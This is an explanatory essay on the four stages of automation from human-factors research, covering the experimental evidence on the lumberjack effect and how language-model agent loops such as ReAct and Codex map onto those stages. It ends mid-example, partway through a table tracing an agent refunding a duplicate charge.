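# The Four Stages of Automation in Language-Model Agents

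## What are the four stages of automation, and what is an agent loop?

Automation means giving a machine some or all of a job that a person used to do. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with equipment, have long disagreed about how much of a job to automate and which part. One of their most influential schemes divides the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can then automate one stage almost completely and leave another to a person.

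A language model is a program that reads text and generates more text. A language-model agent is a newer kind of automation that connects a language model to tools, so that what the model writes can start a web search, change a file or make a payment. Agents run in a loop in which the model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes again. The four-stage scheme dates from 2000 and grew out of work on air traffic control, long before anyone built such a loop, so applying it to agents requires a fairly precise understanding of both.

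### Four kinds of work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They started with a simplified picture of a person doing a task without help. She takes in data through her senses and attends to some of it. She perceives what is there, holds it in working memory and draws inferences. Then she decides what to do and does it.

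A machine could take over any of these steps, which gives four stages of automation. Information acquisition covers sensing, searching for, filtering and retrieving data. Information analysis combines the data into an assessment, a diagnosis or a prediction. Decision selection picks one of the possible actions, and action implementation carries it out.

Medical equipment provides an example of each stage. A monitor that sounds an alert when a patient's symptoms become abnormal automates information acquisition. A program that uses the symptoms to make a diagnosis automates information analysis. If the program also recommends a treatment, it automates decision selection, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug automates action implementation. The stages are largely independent. A physician may accept an automatic diagnosis and choose the treatment herself, or make the diagnosis herself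 and let a machine choose the treatment.

Diagnosis and the choice of treatment are separate steps, even if most doctors would go from one to the other without noticing. Concluding that a patient probably has sepsis is an assessment of her condition, while deciding to give her antibiotics within the hour is a choice among actions.

An earlier version of the scheme had three parts. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), whose editors included Wickens and Parasuraman, put all information tasks on a single scale. That scale covered both highlighting the two aircraft that matter most for avoiding a conflict, with the others greyed out, and computing the time until the two would meet. The later model puts these tasks in separate stages, because choosing what a controller sees is a different job from working out what it means. The council also ranked a system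 that accepted requests for information in natural language above one that needed an exact string of keywords, a standard that every language model now meets.

### Levels within a stage

The level of automation is how much of a given stage the machine does. Sheridan and William Verplank had already published a ten-point scale for decision selection in 1978. The National Research Council reprinted a version of it, which runs roughly as follows.

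| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 5 | Acts on its own suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
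| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 1 | Gives no help |

Up to level 4, the computer only advises. At level 5 it acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person objects. From level 7 upward, a person may find out what the computer did but has no built-in chance to prevent it.

The scale therefore measures both who chooses and who executes, and these can vary independently only at the lower levels. At levels 2 to 4, a controller who receives a recommended clearance can speak it to the pilot or send it electronically with a single input. Above level 4, the manual option disappears. For this reason, the National Research Council applied its separate two-value scale for action implementation only to the lower levels of decision automation. So even in the older human-factors work, deciding and acting were less distinct at high levels than the names of the stages suggest.

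The council called its levels qualitative and relative. Sheridan said in 2000 that readers had taken the published descriptions more seriously than he expected. Shneiderman (2020) quotes this remark in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* while criticising the idea of a single scale from human to machine control.

Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single ladder with a separate level for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system's four levels make up its stage profile. A hospital with automatic alerts, automatic diagnosis, a physician who chooses the treatment and a pump that delivers it has a profile of high, high, low, high. If the hospital instead automated the choice of treatment and had the physician make the diagnosis, the amount of automation would arguably be about the same, but the physician's job would be different.

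### What the model simplifies

Parasuraman and colleagues conceded that their four-stage sequence greatly simplifies human information processing, that the stages overlap in time, and that perception and action run in cycles rather than in a straight line from stimulus to response. A driver in fog leans forward to see the road, and what she sees changes how she steers, which changes what she sees next. The National Research Council had earlier made a similar concession about both people and machines, saying that acquiring information and selecting actions interact through feedback loops but are convenient to consider separately.

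The four stages were meant as a convenient way to sort a machine's functions. A fair test of the scheme is whether a designer can set the level of automation at one stage without also setting it at the others. Cycles in human thinking are not a strong objection on that test. Designers could usually set the levels separately with the equipment of the time, because a radar, a program that predicts conflicts and a data link to the cockpit are separate systems, and an aviation authority can install one without another.

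### How designers were to use it

A designer begins by asking which stages to automate and picks a provisional level for each. The primary criteria for judging that choice are its effects on the people who will work with the system. Four of these matter most in the model:

- mental workload
- situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next
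- complacency, or the failure to check a machine that is usually right
- the decay of skills that a person no longer practises

The procedure considers people first because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman and colleagues put it. When software detects conflicts for a controller, her new job is to watch the software. The National Research Council listed monitoring for rare, unexpected events among the things controllers do badly.

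The designer then applies secondary criteria to the remaining levels. The main ones are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, but practical matters also count, such as how easily the system fits with existing ones. If the result on any criterion is poor, the designer goes back and chooses a different stage or level.

Air traffic control shows how the consequences of errors can guide decisions about what to automate. A computer can reasonably decide to hand an aircraft over to another controller, because the consequences are predictable and the risk is low. Sending an instruction to an aircraft is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. The National Research Council concluded that the more uncertain a task is, the lower the maximum level of automation for its decisions should be. This conclusion rested more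 on expert judgement than on experimental results, and most experiments comparing the stages came later.

Reliability is harder to apply because the designer needs to know it in advance. The council warned against trusting a figure such as 0.997 for a whole system. Such a figure is an estimate of an average, and its uncertainty tends to be large when the probability is close to one. It also leaves out any failure the analysts did not imagine. The council doubted that any analyst would have foreseen a construction worker cutting the power to New York's radar approach control with a backhoe. It thought the human and the software were the two components whose reliability was hardest to estimate.

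### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns one stretch of text into another. To make an agent, engineers surround it with an ordinary program, often called a harness, that feeds it text and acts on what it writes. Researchers tried this pattern earlier, most visibly in a method called ReAct, and it is now standard. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes it as the core of every AI agent and explains the version inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent.

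The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, facts about the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model. If the model responds with a message to the user, the loop ends. The model's output may instead include a tool call, a piece of structured output that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a command to display a particular file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it and adds the result, called the observation, to the end of the prompt. The harness then sends the lengthened prompt back to the model.

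The tools on the list can vary widely. Bolin's example includes a shell for running commands on the user's machine, a web search, a weather service the user has connected, and a tool for updating the agent's plan for the task. The harness receives each request in the same form, as a name and some arguments.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short job in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and the observation shows three failures. It then requests the contents of two files, the code and its tests. On the third pass it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three succeed. Its fourth output tells the user about the fix and contains no tool call, so the loop ends. Nobody specified this sequence of steps in advance. A bigger job, such as reorganising a whole module, can chain dozens of tool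 calls.

GitHub describes its own agent in nearly the same terms. Each pass through the loop is exactly one call to the model, and on each pass the output either requests more tools or answers the user. For a question about how some feature of a program works, the agent might search the code, read a few files, read several more and then reply, without changing anything. The loop is the same one that edits code in Anthropic's example. (The companies' vocabulary differs on one point that can confuse a reader of their manuals. Anthropic and GitHub use "turn" for a single pass, while OpenAI uses it for everything between a user's message and the final reply.)

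In Codex, the harness sends the conversation history again with every call to the model, because each request has to stand alone. The text that the model can read at a given moment is its context, which consists of instructions, tool descriptions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and all the observations so far. Every model has a context window, which is the limit on the length of this text, and Bolin notes that an agent could use it up by making hundreds of tool calls. Codex responds by compacting the conversation, which means replacing it with a shorter version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does the same. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request.

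The loop normally stops when the model produces output without a tool call, which may be an answer or a question to the user. A developer can also stop the loop by capping the number of passes or the money spent. With a cap of two passes, the agent in the test-fixing example would have run the tests and read the files but stopped before making the edit. In Anthropic's software, neither cap applies unless the developer sets it. Errors and refusals also end some runs.

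The harness also lets a person step in. Because the model can only request an action, the harness can check each tool call before running it. A developer can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's permission for the rest. When the harness denies a call, the model receives the denial as an observation and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A harness can also schedule tool calls to avoid conflicts. Claude Code can run several read-only tools at once, but it runs tools that change something one at a time.

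A hospital can use four separate devices for the alert, the diagnosis, the recommendation and the injection, and it sets the level of automation at each stage by choosing which devices to install. In the test-fixing example, a single model made every request between the user's message and the repaired code, using each result in its next request. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for such cycles in people. Can a designer still set four separate levels when the machine also runs in cycles? If the loop does blur the stages, would it help to split the agent into a planner and an executor, divide the work among specialised agents, or have a person approve the plan before the agent acts?

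## Why does it matter which stage is automated?

Setting a separate level for each stage is useful only if it matters which stage is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues expected that it would, and researchers have since run many experiments to test this. They usually give people different kinds of automated help, let them get used to it, and then make it fail. In the laboratory, people who receive more help generally perform better while it works and worse when it fails. It is less clear at which of the four stages automation begins to cause this drop in performance, or whether the drop occurs in experienced professionals at all.

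### Degree of automation

To compare such experiments, researchers needed a way to rank systems from less to more automated. The four levels in a stage profile do not produce a ranking by themselves. Wickens and several co-workers therefore introduced the degree of automation, often shortened to DOA. It rests on three postulates, which apply when the two systems are otherwise alike:

1. A higher level within a stage counts as more automation.
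2. A later stage counts as more automation than an earlier one.
3. Higher levels at a greater number of stages therefore also count as more automation.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) illustrates the ranking with alarms. A general alarm, which only indicates that something is wrong, has a low degree of automation. An alarm that names the specific problem has a higher degree because it does more of the analysis. A system that also recommends a response has a still higher degree because it extends to decision selection.

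The postulate about later stages is a choice about how to measure automation, and it has some odd results. Under it, a hospital that automates everything except diagnosis has a higher degree of automation than one that automates everything except the choice of treatment, even though each leaves one of the four stages to the physician.

Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by how automated they are. Suppose one program produces a complete diagnosis but offers nothing on treatment, while another leaves the diagnosis to the physician and lists some treatments she might consider. The first has a high level of automation at an early stage, and the second has a low level at a later stage. Deciding which is more automated would require a rule for weighing level against stage, and the researchers who set out the postulates doubted that anyone could construct one. The measure is ordinal, so it can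 rank some systems but cannot show how far apart they are.

### The lumberjack effect

Wickens gave the name "lumberjack effect", after the way taller trees fall harder, to the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of software that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient. While the software is right, surgeons with the more automated version should be faster and more accurate and find the work easier. If it makes an error, they should do worse than surgeons with the less automated version.

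When automation fails, the two quantities that matter most are return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task after taking over, and situation awareness, which is how well they understand what the system is doing. Situation awareness is supposed to explain return-to-manual performance. As the machine does more, the person has less to do, attends to other things and loses track of the system. When she has to take over, she must first work out what state it is in.

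To measure situation awareness, researchers may pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask participants for current values, or they may hand out a questionnaire afterwards. Some infer it from mistakes, such as following advice that the instruments contradict. These methods do not always give the same results.

How failure performance changes as automation increases also matters to a designer. If it stayed level up to some degree of automation and only then dropped, she could automate up to that point without reducing it. If it fell steadily from the start, every gain in routine performance would reduce failure performance, and she would have to weigh that loss against the gain, considering how often the machine is likely to fail.

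### One experiment in detail

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within range by itself. When an alarm sounded, the student had to work out which of nine malfunctions had occurred, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. As side tasks, the student also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

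Four groups of 14 students took part. The control group had no aid. The second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, which is information analysis. The third group's aid also listed the actions to take, which adds decision selection. The fourth group had the most automated aid, which also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. This corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale.

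The students learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session and came back on another day for the experiment, which had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. In the next three, the aided groups used their aids, which diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block and then got one wrong. The researchers removed the aids for the last block.

While the aids worked, all three groups diagnosed almost every fault correctly, up from somewhat over 80% by hand. The students whose aid also acted took about 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with about 28 seconds in each of the other two groups. Adding a list of actions to the diagnosis made no measurable difference to speed.

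After the aids disappeared, the groups diagnosed faults with similar accuracy and speed but differed in how well they kept the oxygen level in range. The students who had acted themselves were considerably better at this than in the first block, presumably because of practice, while those whose aid had acted for them were slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak.

The wrong diagnosis had a much larger effect, and the stage of automation made no significant difference to it. Six of the 14 students with the diagnostic aid accepted it, as did seven with the aid that listed actions and five with the aid that acted. In the control group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Having to choose and carry out the actions did not protect students who started from a false diagnosis. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every display they needed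 to discover the error, so failure to check was not the main problem. These 11 spent less time on each display than the students who noticed the error, and may have looked without taking in what they saw.

### Eighteen experiments together

Individual experiments of this kind have given conflicting results, so members of Wickens's group pooled 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They included only experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original publications gave effect sizes, so the group ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then by how well people did. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

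A statistic called Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of conditions, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition has the better result in every pair, and −1 if it has the worse result in every pair. A value near zero means that the rankings have no consistent relation.

The space capsule experiment, for example, had four conditions, which make six pairs. When the aids were reliable, the more automated condition did better in five pairs, and the sixth, between the diagnostic aid and the aid that listed actions, was a tie. With a correction for ties, tau is 5 divided by the square root of 6 × 5, or +.91. This is the value in the meta-analysis for routine performance in that experiment.

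The group averaged the taus across experiments, with these results.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better in 12, no relation in 3, worse in 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | Worse in 5, little or no relation in 3, better in 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Worse in 5, no relation in 4, better in 2 |
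| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | Lower in 6, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |

The averages are all consistent with the lumberjack effect, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the drawbacks. If automation had no effect on routine performance, an average as high as +.51 would occur by chance about once in 2,000. The corresponding probability is about 3 in 100 for return-to-manual performance and just under 5 in 100 for situation awareness. These probabilities count only effects in the direction the group predicted. Counting effects in either direction would double them, and neither drawback would then meet the usual threshold for statistical significance of 5 in 100.

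Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference produces a value of +1 or −1, whether the slower group needs one more second or one more minute. But a small experiment may miss a real difference and contribute a zero. The researchers acknowledged that this coarse method could have led them to underestimate the effects.

### The boundary between analysis and decision

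The meta-analysis's most influential result came from six of its 18 experiments, which compared an aid that stopped at information analysis with one that went on to select actions. The average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 overall. Wickens's group concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when automation moves from analysis to decision selection. They advised designers who worry about such failures to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. Wickens drew the line in the same place in a 2021 talk for NASA, where he simplified the four stages to two: assessing the situation ("what's going on") and deciding and acting ("what do we do?").

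A correlation of −.90 is very strong, but only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. One was the space capsule experiment, with a tau of −.82, and the other was a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers, with a tau of −1. Their average is −.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Two of the three researchers, Manzey and Onnasch, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. That is no reason to distrust their data, but the figure includes no results from any other laboratory.

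The space capsule experiment shows no drop at the boundary in question. After the aids disappeared, the students who had received only diagnoses and those who had received lists of actions did about equally well, and both did better than the students whose aid had acted for them. Comparing the three groups in pairs gives one tie and two pairs in which more automation was worse. Dividing −2 by the square root of 3 × 2 gives −.82, the value in the meta-analysis, so this whole correlation comes from the step between decision selection and action implementation.

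Experiments in which the aid stays in service but gives bad advice are better evidence for the boundary. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane and left the response to the pilot. The other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots with a wrong aid did worse than pilots with none, especially if the aid recommended a response. Many pilots followed the recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

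Similarly, in an experiment on military command decisions (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), bad advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one best option. This makes sense because a pilot who receives only a diagnosis still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that something does not fit. A specific recommendation lets her skip that step. However, the pattern is not universal, since students in the space capsule experiment accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three aids.

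If an agent breaks down completely, the person using it knows she has to take over, but she may no longer be able to. She first has to realise that something is wrong if the agent gives her bad advice instead.

Wickens's group proposed that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, and that they lose this awareness when a machine chooses for them. They compared this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better if they produced it themselves. The idea is plausible, but the space capsule experiment offers it little support. Students with a list of recommended actions had no need to choose anything, and they still returned to manual work about as well as students who had planned their own. Both groups carried out the actions by hand, so ordinary practice could explain the result.

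Other experiments disagree about whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People with the more automated aid were better at taking over after it broke down, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But they had a fixed interval in which to veto, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice also affected the results. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found the opposite when 36 people operated a simulated robotic arm. Later stages of automation improved performance and lowered workload when they were reliable, but performance suffered severely when they failed.

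### Professional operators

All but four of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Someone who has run a control room for ten years might not lose track as easily as a student who learned the task the day before.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants, examined the four exceptions in their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Two of the experiments used military personnel on tasks that did not fully match their expertise. Of the other two, one used air traffic controllers and the other used airline pilots. More automation went with better routine performance among the pilots and worse routine performance in one of the military experiments. The remaining two experiments showed no relation. Only the experiment with controllers measured return to manual, and its tau was zero. Jamieson and Skraaning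 accepted that the lumberjack effect might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but saw little evidence for it in complex work.

Their description of the evidence is accurate, but some of the zeros mean little because the samples were so small. One of the military experiments had six participants, and the other had three in each condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. Eight crews worked through procedures under four conditions, starting with manual operation and increasing the share of the work done by a computerised system. During a test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. Later disturbances made the stuck valve a problem again, and the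 crew had to close another valve to keep the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant.

The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would have lower workload, poorer situation awareness and more trouble with the fault. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how crews handled the fault, and situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. This effect was large, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation in their measure of situation awareness.

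Wickens and colleagues replied in the same journal that this was not a proper test, and gave five reasons. The most serious is that a valve in the plant failed, while the lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation that helps the operator. A system that helps people manage faults might well make them better at it while the system keeps working. The measure of situation awareness was also unusual. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed.

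They also objected that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own opinions. The operators had reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, which is what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and maintained their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios to improve the chance of detecting an effect, but again found no effect on response time or task performance. They also noted that the meta-analysis had itself counted indirect signs, such as errors, as evidence of lost situation awareness.

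Both sides have a point about measurement. The added data weaken the complaint about sample size. The lack of a routine measure matters less than it may seem, since researchers can test whether automation hurts performance when something fails without also measuring how much it helps in routine operation. The objection about the valve is stronger. The experiment is good evidence that more automated procedures did not make these crews noticeably worse at handling a fault in the plant, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the procedure system had told them to take the wrong step.

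### What counts as a failure

That objection led Skraaning and Jamieson to argue more broadly, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, so nobody can tell which failures fairly test a prediction. In most experiments, an automatic function stops or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. Real accidents are often more complicated. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, faulty sensor data triggered an automatic function at the wrong time, but the automation did what its designers intended with the information it had.

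They proposed separating three kinds of failure. In an elementary failure, a single function breaks, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic failure arises from the connections between parts, as when a faulty sensor gives a working controller false readings. The third kind is a breakdown between the person and the machine, as when the machine enters a mode that the operator cannot see. By this standard, a stuck valve that prevents an automatic procedure from continuing is a legitimate failure to test.

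Fifteen commentaries followed. One critic of the nuclear experiment agreed that the stuck valve was a relevant failure, but repeated the other four objections and added that crews who had seen one stuck valve would expect another. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that some crews never found the solution, even after several scenarios. Another commentator suggested Bayesian statistics, which, unlike the usual tests, can measure how strongly a null result supports the absence of an effect. The commentators widely agreed that the failures in most experiments are too uniform and too unlike those in real workplaces.

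The exchange did not settle the original question. Wickens and colleagues had said in 2020 that it was an open question whether the effect was relevant to complex work, and Skraaning and Jamieson still held in 2024 that no experiment in a realistic setting had shown a reliable pattern. A decisive experiment would need experienced operators, automation that itself goes wrong at different stages, and enough crews to detect a moderate effect. The sceptics' critics also cite aircraft accidents in which experienced pilots lost track of what their automation was doing. These accidents show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often it occurs at each stage of automation.

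Laboratory evidence for the effect continues to accumulate. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people managed simulated air traffic with automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been working with a lower degree of automation stepped in faster than those who had been working with a higher degree.

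Wickens advises designers to support diagnosis rather than decision-making if a failure would be serious. In slides for the National Academies in 2021, he added that this gives up some of the benefits of automation. The advice is a reasonable precaution. The experiments on bad recommendations support it more than the −.90 does, and the space capsule experiment is a warning that a wrong diagnosis can mislead people just as badly.

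All these experiments involved people who first learned to do the task themselves. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, notes that the classic effects have been found only among trained operators in bounded domains, and leaves open whether they persist, intensify or change when untrained people use generative AI. Most of the "trained operators" were students with a few hours of practice, so the gap between them and untrained users may be smaller than it sounds. Even so, every student in the space capsule experiment could diagnose a fault by hand before getting the aid, whereas someone who asks an agent to write a program in a language she has never learned can't fall back on writing it herself.

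## Do the four stages stay separate when an agent reasons and acts in one loop?

Wickens advises automating diagnosis but not decision-making, which requires a designer to be able to stop the machine between the two. Separate devices in a hospital make this possible. In an agent, the same model searches, interprets what it finds, chooses a response and requests the action, and the method that made this arrangement popular deliberately mixed reasoning with action.

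### Thoughts as actions

Until 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. A model could reason in writing before answering a question (chain-of-thought prompting) or pick actions in a game or on a website. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had one model alternate between reasoning and acting.

At step t, the agent has a context, cₜ, which contains everything it has observed and done so far. A policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each action aₜ in that context. Normally the agent chooses from a set A of actions it can take in its environment, such as searching Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. Yao and colleagues call an action from L a thought.

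If the policy picks an action from A, the environment carries it out and returns an observation. If it picks a thought, nothing happens outside the model. The thought is added to the context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and the policy uses this longer context to pick its next action. Searches, purchases and thoughts all come from one policy, which in practice is one language model.

The line between A and L is clear, but it doesn't match the four stages. In the simulated online shop that Yao and colleagues used, A includes both searching for products, which is information acquisition, and buying one, which is action implementation. L also covers more than one stage. One thought in their Wikipedia examples compares two dates ("1844 < 1989"), which is information analysis. Another sets out what to search for first and what to find next, which is decision selection.

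Some actions belong to two stages at once. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, the command "go to cabinet 1" moves the agent and also reveals what is on the cabinet.

Yao and colleagues tested the method mainly on PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. They gave it one to six worked examples, in which a person had written thoughts alongside the actions. Thoughts and actions alternated on the Wikipedia tasks, while on the household and shopping tasks the model chose when to write a thought. The success rates were as follows.

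| Test | Actions only | Reasoning only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia passages) | 25.7% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| Fever (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 58.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks, best of six prompts) | 45% | – | 71% |
| WebShop (buying a product that fits a request) | 30.1% | – | 40.0% |

Thoughts helped most on the two tasks that needed many actions. Without them, the agent in the simulated house often failed to break its goal into parts or lost track of where things were. But on HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than a model that reasoned from memory alone.

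The researchers examined 50 wrong answers from each of these two methods. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of the model that worked from memory and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused more of ReAct's failures (47%, against 16%), sometimes because it repeated the same thoughts and actions. Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. The best results on both Wikipedia tests came from combinations that switched to the second method when the first did not produce a confident answer.

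### Whether the mixing mattered

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that mixing thoughts with actions was the reason ReAct worked. They tested four newer models on ALFWorld and changed only the worked examples.

In the original examples, a thought appears when it becomes relevant. The agent opens a cabinet, then notes that it has found the spray bottle and next needs to take it. Verma and colleagues moved all the thoughts to the start of each example and reworded them, so this one became "once I find a spraybottle, next I need to take it". In another variation, they used stock phrases of encouragement that contained nothing about the task. In a third, they left the thoughts unchanged but took both examples from a different kind of household task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each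 model completed.

| Model | Original ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Stock phrases | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models improved by 17 to 20 percentage points when the thoughts came first. Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse, with 30 successes instead of 34, but it attempted only 60 tasks, so the difference could easily be chance. Verma and colleagues attributed ReAct's success to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, rather than to the content of the thoughts or to mixing them with actions.

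The last column strongly supports the role of resemblance, and the GPT results are good evidence that the thoughts did not need to be spread among the actions. The conclusion about content is weaker because Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models with the original prompts, fell from 34 successes to 18 with stock phrases.

This experiment moved the written reasoning but kept the loop, so the agent still took one action at a time and read each observation before taking the next. It also had to recognise a spray bottle when one appeared, even if it wrote no thought about it. So a designer could not use this result to justify putting all the analysis before all the action.

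*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a longer version of the study, added the WebShop test and more models, including GPT-4o, and reached the same conclusions. It also pointed out that the thoughts can be moved to the start only because ALFWorld does not change dynamically. Many real tasks do. For instance, while an agent is working on a customer's refund, an employee may issue the same refund.

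The models in both versions are now old, and they learned to write thoughts from a few examples in the prompt. Current models reason between tool calls without such examples, so the finding about resemblance may not apply to them.

### Reasoning between tool calls in current models

MacStories credits Anthropic with introducing this built-in form of reasoning between tool calls in Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. The main American laboratories now describe it in their instructions for developers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude pauses at a tool call to wait for outside information, then continues the same response when the result arrives.

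OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists thinking between tool calls as a feature of GPT-5.5, and tells developers to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each result so that it can continue from there. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* similarly describes a function call as a step within one exchange, where the model needs a result to continue reasoning. In these descriptions, the model does not finish reasoning before it starts acting.

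Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares a model reasoning only at the start with one that also reasons between tool calls. In its example, a user asks for the total revenue from 150 units at $50 each, and how it compares with average monthly revenue. If the model reasons only at the start, it plans both steps, calls a calculator, queries a database and answers that $7,500 is 44% above the average. If it can also reason between calls, it makes the same two calls and gives the same answer, but writes something after each result. After the calculator returns, it records a finding and then chooses an action: "Got $7,500. Now I should query the database to compare".

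When the model reasons only at the start, the database query follows the calculator's result with no written reasoning between them. The model still has to produce the right query, so a missing thought doesn't mean that no analysis or decision took place. Even when a thought is written, it may not accurately record either one.

Anthropic has also tried something closer to ReAct's idea of a thought as an action. It proposed a "think" tool that a model could call just to reason in the middle of a task, but now recommends the built-in reasoning instead in most cases.

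The closest thing to a modern test of this comes from MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company. It compared keeping its M2 model's earlier reasoning in the context with discarding it. Keeping it raised the score from 64 to 87 on Tau², which simulates customer service, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the score rose only from 67.2 to 69.4.

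These results don't contradict Verma and colleagues, because MiniMax varied whether M2 could reread its earlier reasoning, not whether it reasoned between calls. Some of the gain may also come from M2 having been trained with its earlier reasoning available. The results still suggest that a current agent's later steps can depend heavily on the reasoning behind its earlier ones, particularly in customer service. A closer test would let a current model reason only before its first tool call and measure how much worse it did.

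### A double charge, step by step

Suppose a customer complains to an online shop that it charged her twice for one order, and the shop's agent handles the case. The agent can look up accounts, search the shop's policies and issue refunds. It might go through the loop five times.

| Pass | What the model produces | What it gets back | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for the customer's charges in the past week | Two settled charges of $48, two minutes apart, for one order | Information acquisition |
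| 2 | A request for the refund policy | Duplicate charges qualify for a refund within 60 days, once both have settled | Information acquisition |
| 3 | Reasoning that the second charge is a duplicate | – | Information analysis |
| 3 | Reasoning that it should return the money to her card, not offer store credit or ask an employee | – | Decision selection |
| 3 | A request to refund $48 | Confirmation | Action implementation |
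| 4 | A request for the account again | One charge and one pending refund | Information acquisition |
| 5 | A message telling the customer about the refund | – | Information analysis, then action implementation |

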